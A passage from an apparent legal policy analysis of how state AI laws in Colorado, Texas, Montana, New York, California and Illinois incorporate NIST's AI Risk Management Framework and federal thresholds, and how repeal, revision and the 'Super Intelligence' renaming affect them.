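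If NIST had withdrawn the AI RMF, a company could still have argued that the last published edition was the "latest version". That is a natural reading of the phrase, and it makes the phrase somewhat safer than "as amended". The more immediate problem was deciding what compliance meant, because the AI RMF sets no threshold for it. The legislature left the attorney general to decide that by rule.

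Two less prominent references worked differently. The act defined "red teaming" as whatever NIST "defined or used" the term to mean, without naming a document or a date, so a new NIST glossary could have changed the definition. This would have mattered little, since testing was only one of three ways to discover a violation. The act also exempted systems that complied with a federal agency's standards, if those standards were at least as strict as Colorado's. If an agency had weakened its standards below that level, companies relying on them would have lost the exemption and come under state law.

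### Texas's safe harbor

Texas's AI act, in effect since January 1, 2026, bans a short list of uses, most of them defined by intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The act does not require companies to follow a NIST document, but it refers to one in a list of reasons why a court may not hold a defendant liable.

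One clause of the Texas provision gives a defense to a company that complies with the Generative AI Profile and discovers its violation through an internal review. A company that follows the whole Profile but first hears of its violation from the attorney general has no defense under this clause. Fryc instead summarizes the provision as a defense for companies that comply with the AI RMF. Compliance with the Profile is not required if the company finds the violation through red-teaming, feedback from another developer or deployer, or following a state agency's guidelines. Unlike Colorado, Texas does not require the company to cure the violation to use the defense.

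The Texas attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing and can't sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its internal policies where necessary. The act also presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. The safe harbor therefore matters most for violations that can't be cured, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. If the reference to the NIST framework failed, a company relying on internal review would have to show that it followed another recognized framework.

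Texas's choice of the Generative AI Profile is odd. Of the two NIST documents, the Profile is easier to withdraw, since no statute specifically requires NIST to keep it. It also covers only generative AI, while the Texas act covers all AI systems. Much of the Profile would be irrelevant to a bank with a conventional credit-scoring model, which would probably use the AI RMF itself as "another" recognized framework. A company that relied on the Profile could do the same if NIST withdrew it.

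Texas officials worried about a more direct federal threat. In his signing message, Governor Greg Abbott noted that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. He signed the bill because the final form of federal law was unclear. Such a ban would have stopped Texas from enforcing the act, however its drafters had worded the reference to NIST.

### Montana's duty to consider

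Montana's act mainly limits government. It protects a "right to compute" by requiring a compelling reason for any state or local restriction on the lawful use of computing resources. But Section 4 regulates AI users. When an AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes a recognized framework into account. The original bill also required the ability to switch the facility back to human control, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, but legislators removed that requirement.

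A company has little to lose if this reference fails. It would still need a reasonable policy, and the act contains no penalty for failing to write one. The company also does not have to write the policy until after it deploys the system, so the framework need not influence the decision to deploy.

In an error unrelated to federal policy, Section 4 cites the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning 42001. The codified version, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), has the same number. A court would almost certainly disregard the error because the text says the standard is for AI and also allows other frameworks. If the law had cited only the number and allowed no alternatives, the missing digit could have caused a dispute.

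The last sentence of section 4 creates the stronger federal link by treating any plan "prepared under federal requirements" as compliance. The Montana Legislature did not require the federal plan to be as strict as the state's own standard, or even to mention AI risk. If a federal agency imposed a very light planning requirement on power companies, a plan that met it would satisfy Montana too. If the agency later dropped the requirement, companies would have to write a policy under Montana's own standard. Biden's abandoned plan to make AI RMF-based guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure could have produced federal plans of this kind.

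### How the 2026 bills word the reference

Legislators elsewhere have kept borrowing outside standards. Fryc sorts the bills pending in 2026 into three groups, and the wording differs between them.

Bills on automated decisions name the standards most directly. Under Washington's HB 2157, a company that follows the AI RMF or ISO 42001 would be presumed to conform to the law. New York's S 1169 would require developers and deployers to have a risk management policy that conforms to the AI RMF or to another standard the state attorney general designates. As Fryc describes it, the New York bill would depend on NIST more heavily than Colorado's act did, because Colorado required a policy to be reasonable in light of the framework, which leaves more room for judgment than requiring it to conform. New York's main protection against a change to the federal framework would then be the attorney general's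 power to designate an alternative.

A second group of bills, including Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792, would shield companies from product liability suits. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet covering training data, foreseeable risks and red-team results. Deployers would need a risk management framework that incorporates external standards. These safe harbors would cover injured people's claims for damages, whereas the one in Texas applies only when the attorney general sues.

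Bills on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, mostly refer to "industry-consensus best practices" and to national or international standards in general, rather than naming NIST or ISO. Illinois SB 3312, Illinois HB 4799 and Utah HB 286 are examples. No single federal agency can make such wording meaningless by withdrawing a document, but a company has to work out which practices count.

Fryc points out that most of the bills also don't specify who decides whether a framework is "recognized". The enacted Texas and Montana provisions have the same gap. While the AI RMF is available, few companies have a reason to test what the term covers. If NIST withdrew the AI RMF, companies in both states would have to rely on the alternatives, and a judge might have to decide whether, say, a trade association's checklist qualified.

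### Delay, lawsuit and repeal in Colorado

When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, he objected that it created a "complex compliance regime" and wanted the legislature to amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). He soon formed a working group to propose changes. The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

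Attempts to amend the Colorado AI Act failed in the 2025 regular session, and Governor Polis called a special session that August partly to try again, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The participants agreed only on a later start date, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On August 28, Polis signed the delay to June 30, 2026, according to the audit company BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, updated later).

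By then Colorado officials disagreed about whether states should regulate AI at all. EPIC reports that Polis publicly supported a Republican proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, while Attorney General Phil Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state AI laws and singled out Colorado's by name.

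On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists six constitutional claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. The company argued that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to the definition of "algorithmic discrimination," which exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. According to CFO Dive, xAI called that term unconstitutionally vague.

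The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. In its announcement, which did not mention NIST, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said such laws force "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies.

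On the day the federal government intervened, Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend the case and pause enforcement. The federal government filed a similar motion, which a magistrate judge granted on April 27. The order bars Weiser from starting any enforcement, including investigations, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session. Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

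The Colorado General Assembly's official history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that senators introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, and the House passed it 57 to 6 two days later. Polis signed it on May 14, 47 days before the original act was due to start. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted, so no company ever owed the duty tied to the AI RMF or could use the defense.

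The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the framework-based defense. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If the outcome is adverse, they must explain the tool's role within 30 days and give the person a way to correct wrong data. They must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give companies 60 days to cure any violation that can be cured. The act also states that complying with it is no defense under any other law.

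The lawsuit could still affect the new act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine and Taft both counted xAI's 28-day deadline for its next filing from the change in the law, but under the order on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, the 28 days run from the final adoption of the state's rules. Weiser's department held a hearing on draft rules as late as October 26, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. By mid-November the docket listed no injunction motion. Unless the court changes its order, when Colorado's new law takes effect, its only enforcer will be unable to act on violations until two weeks after a ruling on such a motion.

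### Did the NIST reference bring the Colorado act down?

Colorado tied a duty in its AI law to a federal framework and later repealed that duty, but the chronology does not support blaming the repeal on the federal government's change of course. Polis called the act too complex in May 2024, eight months before Trump revoked EO 14110. The AI RMF was still in place when Colorado repealed the duty, and the act allowed three substitutes for it in any case.

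The provisions that Colorado's legislature removed suggest, more strongly than the dates do, that the NIST reference was not the problem. Legislators could have deleted the reference and kept the risk management program, using ISO/IEC 42001 or their own words, but they removed the whole program. They also removed the impact assessments, whose contents the 2024 act had listed in full without mentioning NIST.

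People at the time cited cost and competition. Taft describes years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about the burden on business. Many in the technology industry, he writes, warned that companies would avoid Colorado. The reference may have added slightly to that burden, since companies had to work out what a flexible federal guide required of them. But business groups do not seem to object to outside standards as such. In October 2026, Crenshaw urged Colorado to align its new rules better with existing compliance regimes.

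The federal change of course mattered as pressure on the state law rather than through the document the law cited. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the intervention to the December 2025 order, which set up a task force to litigate over state AI laws. Senators introduced the replacement bill one week after the Justice Department joined the suit, and it dropped every reference to algorithmic discrimination, the main target of the federal complaint. That timing suggests the lawsuit helped break two years of deadlock. However, the approaching June 30 start date explains the timing equally well, and according to Fryc, the working group's revisions to the act had already proposed removing the outside standards.

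Colorado would probably have weakened its law even under a friendlier federal government, though perhaps later and by less. A static reference to the AI RMF, or a full copy of it in the statute, would not have saved the duty. The episode is good evidence that a state AI law can collapse under political and legal pressure, but very weak evidence about incorporation by reference.

### Failed duties and failed safe harbors

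When a reference fails, the effect depends on whether it supported a duty or a safe harbor. Companies freed from a duty save money, but the people it protected lose a safeguard. If a safe harbor fails, the underlying prohibition still applies and companies lose their protection from it. A Texas company that found two incurable violations through internal review would owe nothing if the safe harbor applied, but could owe between $160,000 and $400,000 without it.

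A failed safe harbor could either improve or reduce safety. Greater exposure to penalties gives companies a reason to be more careful. But the Texas defense rewards companies for looking for their own violations, and without that reward an internal review may only produce evidence for the attorney general. A more cynical company might then skip the review to avoid learning of violations, though a cautious one might still do it.

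The two kinds of failure also lead companies to argue for opposite readings of the same words. Suppose Colorado's 2024 act had taken effect and NIST had then withdrawn the AI RMF. A company accused of having an inadequate program would have argued that no "latest version" remained to measure it against. To use the defense, the same company would have argued that the last published version still counted. A court could hardly accept both arguments in one case, but companies might win both in separate cases, because judges dislike penalizing people under unclear rules and dislike taking a defense away from someone who relied on it.

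Legislatures are more likely to repair failed safe harbors than failed duties. Companies that lose protection know it immediately and can hire lobbyists to ask for a fix, while a job applicant who would have benefited from an employer's risk management program may never learn that the duty existed. Colorado's repeal gave companies little reason to complain about losing their defense, because it also removed the duties the defense applied to. The defense had never covered private discrimination suits, which remain possible under other state laws.

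Companies that rely on a safe harbor are hurt if the document it cites is withdrawn, but they benefit if the document is weakened, because they get the same protection for less work. If NIST cut half the recommended actions from the Generative AI Profile, Texas would have to grant immunity for substantial compliance with the shorter list, even though its legislators had not voted on the change. The Texas provision has no equivalent of Colorado's "substantially equivalent" test to prevent this.

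## What happens when NIST rewrites or renames the framework

The laws in Texas and Montana refer to the latest version of a NIST document, so NIST can change what they require of companies by publishing a new edition of the AI RMF, without withdrawing the framework. Since July 2025 the White House has directed NIST to delete certain subjects from the framework and, separately, to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Deleting subjects could reduce what companies have to do. Renaming the framework does not by itself change any duty, but it raises the question of whether a law that cites the old title still applies to the new document.

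### The AI Action Plan's instruction

On July 23, 2025, the White House released America's AI Action Plan, a long list of policies for federal agencies to carry out. One item, in a part about free speech, concerns the AI RMF. According to the notice above the online text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the plan tasked NIST with revising the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change."

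The White House used an ordinary update procedure for a political purpose. Its plan did not itself change the framework's text, and it rescinded nothing because NIST already had the authority to make the changes under the 2020 Act. NIST has always called the AI RMF a "living document", and it promised in the 2023 edition to review the framework with formal public input by 2028.

That makes the result hard to challenge in a state that adopted the latest version. The Texas and Montana legislatures passed their AI laws before the Action Plan came out, knowing that NIST would revise its documents. They may not have expected this revision, but their laws make no exception for updates they would dislike.

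### How far the revision has got

NIST has not finished the revision. In June 2026, NIST's main page on the framework carried the sentence "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." In late August, the notice above the framework's text still described a revised version as "in progress". Neither page gave a publication date or linked to a draft, and there is no sign that NIST had released a new edition by early December.

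Several websites nevertheless describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as if NIST had already published it, but NIST's own pages contradict them. The number is also a guess. Under the numbering scheme in the 2023 edition, the first digit changes only for major revisions, so a version that only deleted some references should be 1.1. A company that rewrote its policies to match a supposed version 2.0 would have a poor basis for a legal defense, because it would be relying on a third party's summary of a document that does not exist.

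By August 2026 the revision had taken 13 months, counted from the Action Plan. NIST says the first edition took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organizations, with a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. If the revision also takes 18 months, it will end in January 2027. Congress requires NIST to collaborate with outside organizations but does not prescribe as many steps as the first edition had, and a few deletions should not need that many. NIST may be planning larger changes, or it may have put other work first.

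Until NIST publishes a new edition, AI RMF 1.0 and the Generative AI Profile remain current, including the passages the White House wants removed. A Texas company that skips those passages now because it expects NIST to delete them is departing from the most recent version.

### NIST's AI center and its capacity

NIST has never had much money or staff for AI policy work. Its best-known effort began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST in November 2023, shortly after Biden signed EO 14110. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, far less than the budgets of the companies whose models it was supposed to test. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before release.

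The institute continued after the order ended, but its first director left in February 2025, and NIST lost other staff in that year's federal job cuts. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and voluntary standards. The new name dropped "safety," but testing models for national security risks remained part of its work.

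This earlier renaming would have affected California's SB 1047 if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to consider guidance from the "U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", a name the institute no longer used by the summer of 2025. Developers would probably have had to treat the renamed center as the same body, since the bill asked them only to consider its guidance and also named NIST.

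However, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads work on the AI RMF, not the center, so changes to the center's name or mission don't change who writes the framework. A shortage of staff may still have slowed the revision, but it can't be the whole explanation, because NIST published a good deal of other material on AI in 2026. In April it released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. In May it held a workshop with more than 400 participants on AI incidents, such as cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from their malfunctions. That work also came from the Action Plan, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the workshop's report. NIST therefore finished at least one product of the plan while the revision of the framework was still pending.

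If the delay continues, the main risk for state laws is that the framework becomes outdated. AI RMF 1.0 dates from January 2023, before companies widely used AI agents, which act on a user's behalf through other software. Until NIST publishes a later version, a law that refers to the latest version has no advantage over one that refers to a fixed version.

### Which passages could go

The three subjects the White House named vary in prominence in the AI RMF. The executive summary does not contain the words "misinformation", "diversity" or "climate". But it refers to risks for "the environment, and the planet", treats sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI, and describes how AI can worsen or reduce "inequitable" outcomes. NIST therefore has to decide whether the instruction covers only the named words or related ideas as well.

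The more important passages are in the framework's Core, which lists the outcomes organizations should aim for, and in the Generative AI Profile, which suggests just over 200 actions for managing 12 risks. The Action Plan's instruction names the framework but not the Profile, which discusses misinformation at much greater length. NIST could revise one without the other, but it would be odd to remove a subject from the framework and keep it in the Profile.

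| Passage | What a company following it does | What the 2020 Act protects |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, Govern 3 | Gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk | Nothing specific |
| AI RMF, Measure 2.11 | Evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | The framework must define fairness and bias |
| AI RMF, Measure 2.12 | Assesses the environmental impact of training and running models | Nothing specific |
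| Profile, "Information Integrity" | Manages the risk that generated content will mislead people, including in large disinformation campaigns | Nothing, since the Act does not require the Profile |
| Profile, "Environmental Impacts" | Tracks the resources that generative models consume | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Profile, "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" | Tests for biased output and uneven performance across groups | Nothing, for the same reason |

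NIST is most likely to remove Govern 3, because it uses almost the exact words of the instruction. Measure 2.11 is safer, because fairness testing is not a diversity program. Congress also requires NIST to define fairness and bias, which it could hardly do in a framework that otherwise ignored them. Still, the Act doesn't require NIST to keep Measure 2.11, and an official who wanted to read "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" broadly could remove it.

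The effect of a deletion depends on the verb in the state law. Montana only requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider the framework, so an operator with a reason to ignore Govern 3 could already do so. New York's pending S 1169 would require conformity with the framework, so deleting Measure 2.12 would end any need to assess environmental impact unless an alternative standard or another law required it.

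Duties that a legislature wrote in its own words would remain. Texas bans the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and that ban does not mention NIST. Neither does ordinary civil rights law. If NIST removed every passage on bias, a landlord who used AI to reject tenants because of their race would be as liable as before.

The landlord would lose a reason to test for bias. Most of the passages at risk cover who reviews a system, what they measure and what they write down. Discrimination would still be illegal, but a company that stops measuring bias is less likely to notice that its system discriminates, and people who suspect discrimination have fewer records to ask for in a lawsuit. This seems to me a more realistic harm from the revision than any change in what state law formally prohibits.

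A new edition could also add to companies' work. The planned critical infrastructure profile, for example, would suggest specific practices for the kind of facility that Montana's law covers. The law names only the framework, so an operator could argue that it need not consider a separate profile, although ignoring federal guidance written for its industry would be unwise.

### The Super Intelligence order

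Trump has disliked the word "artificial" since at least the launch of the Action Plan. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that he complained about the name in his remarks at the launch, tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, and announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations on September 22, 2026. A week later, on the day of the White House Accord with AI companies, he signed EO 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

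The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. It applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, so a new edition of the AI RMF would clearly be covered. The order also declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting, which would make it awkward for NIST to give the old edition's title in a new one.

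Existing regulations, contracts, grants and other earlier documents stay as they are unless an agency, the president or Congress later changes them, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). AI RMF 1.0 and the Generative AI Profile can therefore keep their titles. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an online log of the change, points out that the executive order also gives agencies no date for switching to the new term in new material.

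Trump's drafters defined Super Intelligence by reference, as the technologies that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) calls "artificial intelligence". That paragraph, which EO 14110 and EO 14179 also cited, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, including a simple credit-scoring model. AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a mind that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, so a reader who sees the term in a NIST document could easily conclude that the document does not apply to ordinary software.

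The definition may not last. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to send Trump proposed legislation defining Super Intelligence, possibly with changes to the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but the order requires delivery only to the president, so Kratsios could have met the deadline privately. On December 6, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still described the order as using the borrowed definition.

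A new statutory definition would matter much more than the new name. In its alert, Wiley expects the proposal to affect the National AI Initiative Act, and with it NIST's mandate. If Congress defined Super Intelligence as only the most capable systems and applied that definition to the mandate, the next framework might offer little to a company that uses AI to sort job applications. A state law that adopted the latest version would then refer to guidance on a different subject. That outcome looks unlikely for now. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu, whose bill would require agencies to use the AI RMF, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models at or near superintelligence.

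### How NIST has applied the order

By the afternoon after the signing, NIST had retitled its main page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017, the year of the original page). The page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name, consistent with the exemption for existing documents.

New publications use the new vocabulary, even for events before the order. In the report it published in November 2026, NIST renamed the May workshop the "NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management." NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), published in October, listed "super intelligence" with cybersecurity and privacy as technology risks that organizations manage.

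The most useful precedent for the AI RMF is NIST's (2026) new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalog of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. The previous edition, from March 2025, was numbered NIST AI 100-2. The draft, released on November 9 and open for comment until December 18, is numbered NIST SP 2400-102, part of a new series without "AI" in its name, and its text refers to "Agentic SI Systems". NIST could keep the title because it did not contain "AI", so readers can easily match the two editions.

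The AI RMF will be harder to match. Its full title begins with "Artificial Intelligence", and its number, NIST AI 100-1, is from the same series as the catalog's old number. The Generative AI Profile's title includes the term twice, and its number, AI 600-1, includes the abbreviation. If NIST treats them as it treated the catalog, a new edition of either could have both a different title and a different number.

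Other agencies have been less consistent. Giella found that a State Department page described an AI supply-chain program as an effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. The White House has begun to apply the new name to older documents. According to Inside the Suits, its fact sheet for the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the term became official, but leaves the AI Action Plan's title unchanged. People tracing a federal document can no longer assume that the government will refer to it by its original title.

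### Whether a law still finds a retitled document

If NIST called the next edition the "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework", a state law that adopts the latest version of the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework" would name a title that NIST no longer used. A court would most likely still accept the new document as the latest version. Judges try to identify what the legislature meant, and an outdated name does not usually invalidate a reference if everyone can tell what it refers to. Hartnett's view that courts should follow a statute to its new section number rests on similar reasoning.

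The evidence of continuity would be strong, because the same agency would have revised the same text under the same mandate from Congress, and the order equates the two terms. NIST could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating in the new edition that it replaces AI RMF 1.0. Numbering the new edition 1.1 or 2.0 would also help, since a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework 1.0" would look like a new work.

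A company could still argue the opposite if the new edition were stricter. It would say that AI RMF 1.0 is the last document with the name the legislature used, and that a state should not penalize anyone for failing to guess that a differently named document had replaced it. This argument is weak if NIST announces the replacement clearly, but plausible if NIST reorganizes the material, for instance by folding the Generative AI Profile into the main framework or splitting it into several guides. There would then be no single successor, and a court would have to compare the contents. The court could sensibly use Oregon's test for amended statutes as a guide, even though that test does not apply to federal documents.

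States can prevent the dispute by keeping their own terms and accounting for different federal ones. On September 30, 2026, Newsom ordered California agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government" (quoted in Giella). The order covers how state agencies write and gives courts no guidance on how to treat a renamed source. A similar phrase in a statute that refers to NIST could provide that guidance.

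Companies face a milder version of the problem. Dickey, a lawyer, warns in *AI by any other name?* (September 2026) that they will have to manage two vocabularies that may describe the same systems in some settings but not in others. A compliance officer who searches NIST's site only for "AI" could miss the new edition of a document that the company's legal defense depends on.

A law that fixes the 2023 edition avoids the question of whether a later version applies, but people must still be able to find that edition. NIST warns that the web pages carrying the framework's text "may be updated as new versions of the document become available". The same web address could show different text next year, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should save a copy.

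### An example: a Texas company in 2027

A hypothetical Dallas company rents out apartments and uses a generative AI assistant to answer inquiries and book viewings. In 2026 it builds its risk management program around the Generative AI Profile. Three times in 2027, an employee sets the assistant to turn away applicants of a particular national origin, and an internal review discovers it each time. In this example, the employee's intent counts as the company's, and the violations cannot be cured because the applicants have already rented elsewhere.

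Suppose that on March 1, 2027, NIST replaces the Profile with a "Generative Super Intelligence Profile". The new document drops the actions on misinformation and the environment, and adds tests for AI agents. The company completes those tests on June 1.

| Violation | Discovery | Document the company follows at discovery | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | February 8 | The 2024 Profile | Protected, since no later version exists |
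| February 15 | March 15 | The 2024 Profile | Disputed |
| July 12 | August 9 | The 2027 document | Very likely protected |

The September 2026 order makes no difference to the January violation. The Profile still has its old title and text, and the company follows it.

The February violation is the difficult one, because NIST replaced the Profile between the violation and its discovery. The Texas safe harbor requires substantial compliance with the most recent version but gives no date for measuring it and no grace period after an update. The attorney general could argue that the company must comply at the time of discovery, and by March 15 the new version was the most recent. The company could answer that the version in force at the time of the violation should apply, much as the Supreme Court in *Brown* used the drug list from the time of the earlier state crime. It could add that it still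 substantially complied despite missing a few new tests for two weeks. I expect the company would win, but it could not be sure of that when deciding how to respond to the state's notice.

For the July violation, the company would qualify even if the attorney general argued that a Super Intelligence profile is not a version of the document named in the statute. Texas also accepts another recognized risk management framework for AI systems, and under the order's definition a framework for Super Intelligence is a framework for AI.

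The result for July would be less certain if the company had kept following the 2024 Profile. It could claim that the Profile was still the most recent document with the title in the statute, or that a superseded NIST guide remained a recognized framework. Both claims are arguable, but they would be less persuasive if NIST had announced the replacement prominently and the company had not noticed.

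The deleted actions don't affect this case, because misinformation and the environment are unrelated to turning away tenants. If NIST had also removed the tests for harmful bias, the company could have dropped them and still met the federal standard. But the safe harbor protects only a company that discovers its own violation, and without those tests the August review might have found nothing.

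## Frontier AI laws: copied thresholds and federal equivalence clauses

Texas and Montana left the wording of their borrowed standards to NIST. California, New York and Illinois kept more control in their frontier model laws. They copied a numerical threshold from EO 14110 into their statutes, where no federal official can change it. They also added equivalence clauses, which let a company meet a state duty by complying with a federal standard, but only after a state official has recognized that standard.

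Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, then signed an amendment replacing its text on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text is in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

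All three laws cover "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation. These companies must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

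Each published framework must describe how the company incorporates "national standards", which links it loosely to federal documents. If NIST withdrew the AI RMF, that duty would hardly change. The withdrawal would matter more to a company whose framework promises to follow the AI RMF, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation in California. The company could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

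### How the number outlived the order

Biden's order applied its reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", such as single additions or multiplications. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace this threshold with technical conditions and update them regularly.

Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025, which ended both the federal threshold and the power to update it. Eight months later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same number and wording, and New York and Illinois followed. None of the three statutes mentions EO 14110, so a court applying them never has to decide what a reference to a revoked order means. The hypothetical state law that cited section 3(k) had that problem.

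By then the number had already appeared in state bills, including SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The RAISE Act also used it before being amended, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. A drafter in 2026 could have copied it from another state's bill without reading the federal order.

All three states left out EO 14110's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the order's general threshold. A specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under the order but falls outside the state laws, which cover only general-purpose models. The states also made clear that the operation count includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run.

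Copying can also introduce misprints. The web version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the threshold as "1026" because the exponent isn't superscripted. Read literally, that figure would make every foundation model a frontier model, since a laptop performs 1,026 operations in less than a millionth of a second. A court would surely read it as 10^26, just as it would overlook the missing digit in Montana's citation of the ISO standard.

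### A worked example of 10^26 operations

Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate training computation as about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, a model performs about six operations per parameter, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

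Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters, all active, on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The original training run leaves the model 10% below the threshold. The company then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total is now 1.05 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model in all three states.

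A leading AI chip of 2023 could in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a cluster of 25,000 chips would perform about 10^19 operations per second and take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 29 days.

Faster chips and bigger clusters keep shortening that time. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, chart the training computation of leading models from 2020 to 2025 against California's threshold, on a scale from 10^22 to 10^27. A threshold that only the largest training runs reached in 2023 can become ordinary within a few years.

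### Revising the number without the Commerce Department

A fixed threshold can become wrong in two ways. As computation gets cheaper, the threshold covers models that nobody would call frontier models. As developers learn to do more with less computation, it can miss a dangerous model trained below it. The $500 million revenue test reduces the first problem by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties, but it does not address the second.

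The Commerce Secretary could have dealt with either problem for the whole country under EO 14110. Now each state has to do so separately.

| State | Who reviews the law | First report due | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | January 1, 2027, then yearly | Whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" |
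| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2028, then yearly | Safety incidents, new developments and any recommended updates to the law |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the attorney general | January 1, 2029, then yearly | Much the same as in New York |

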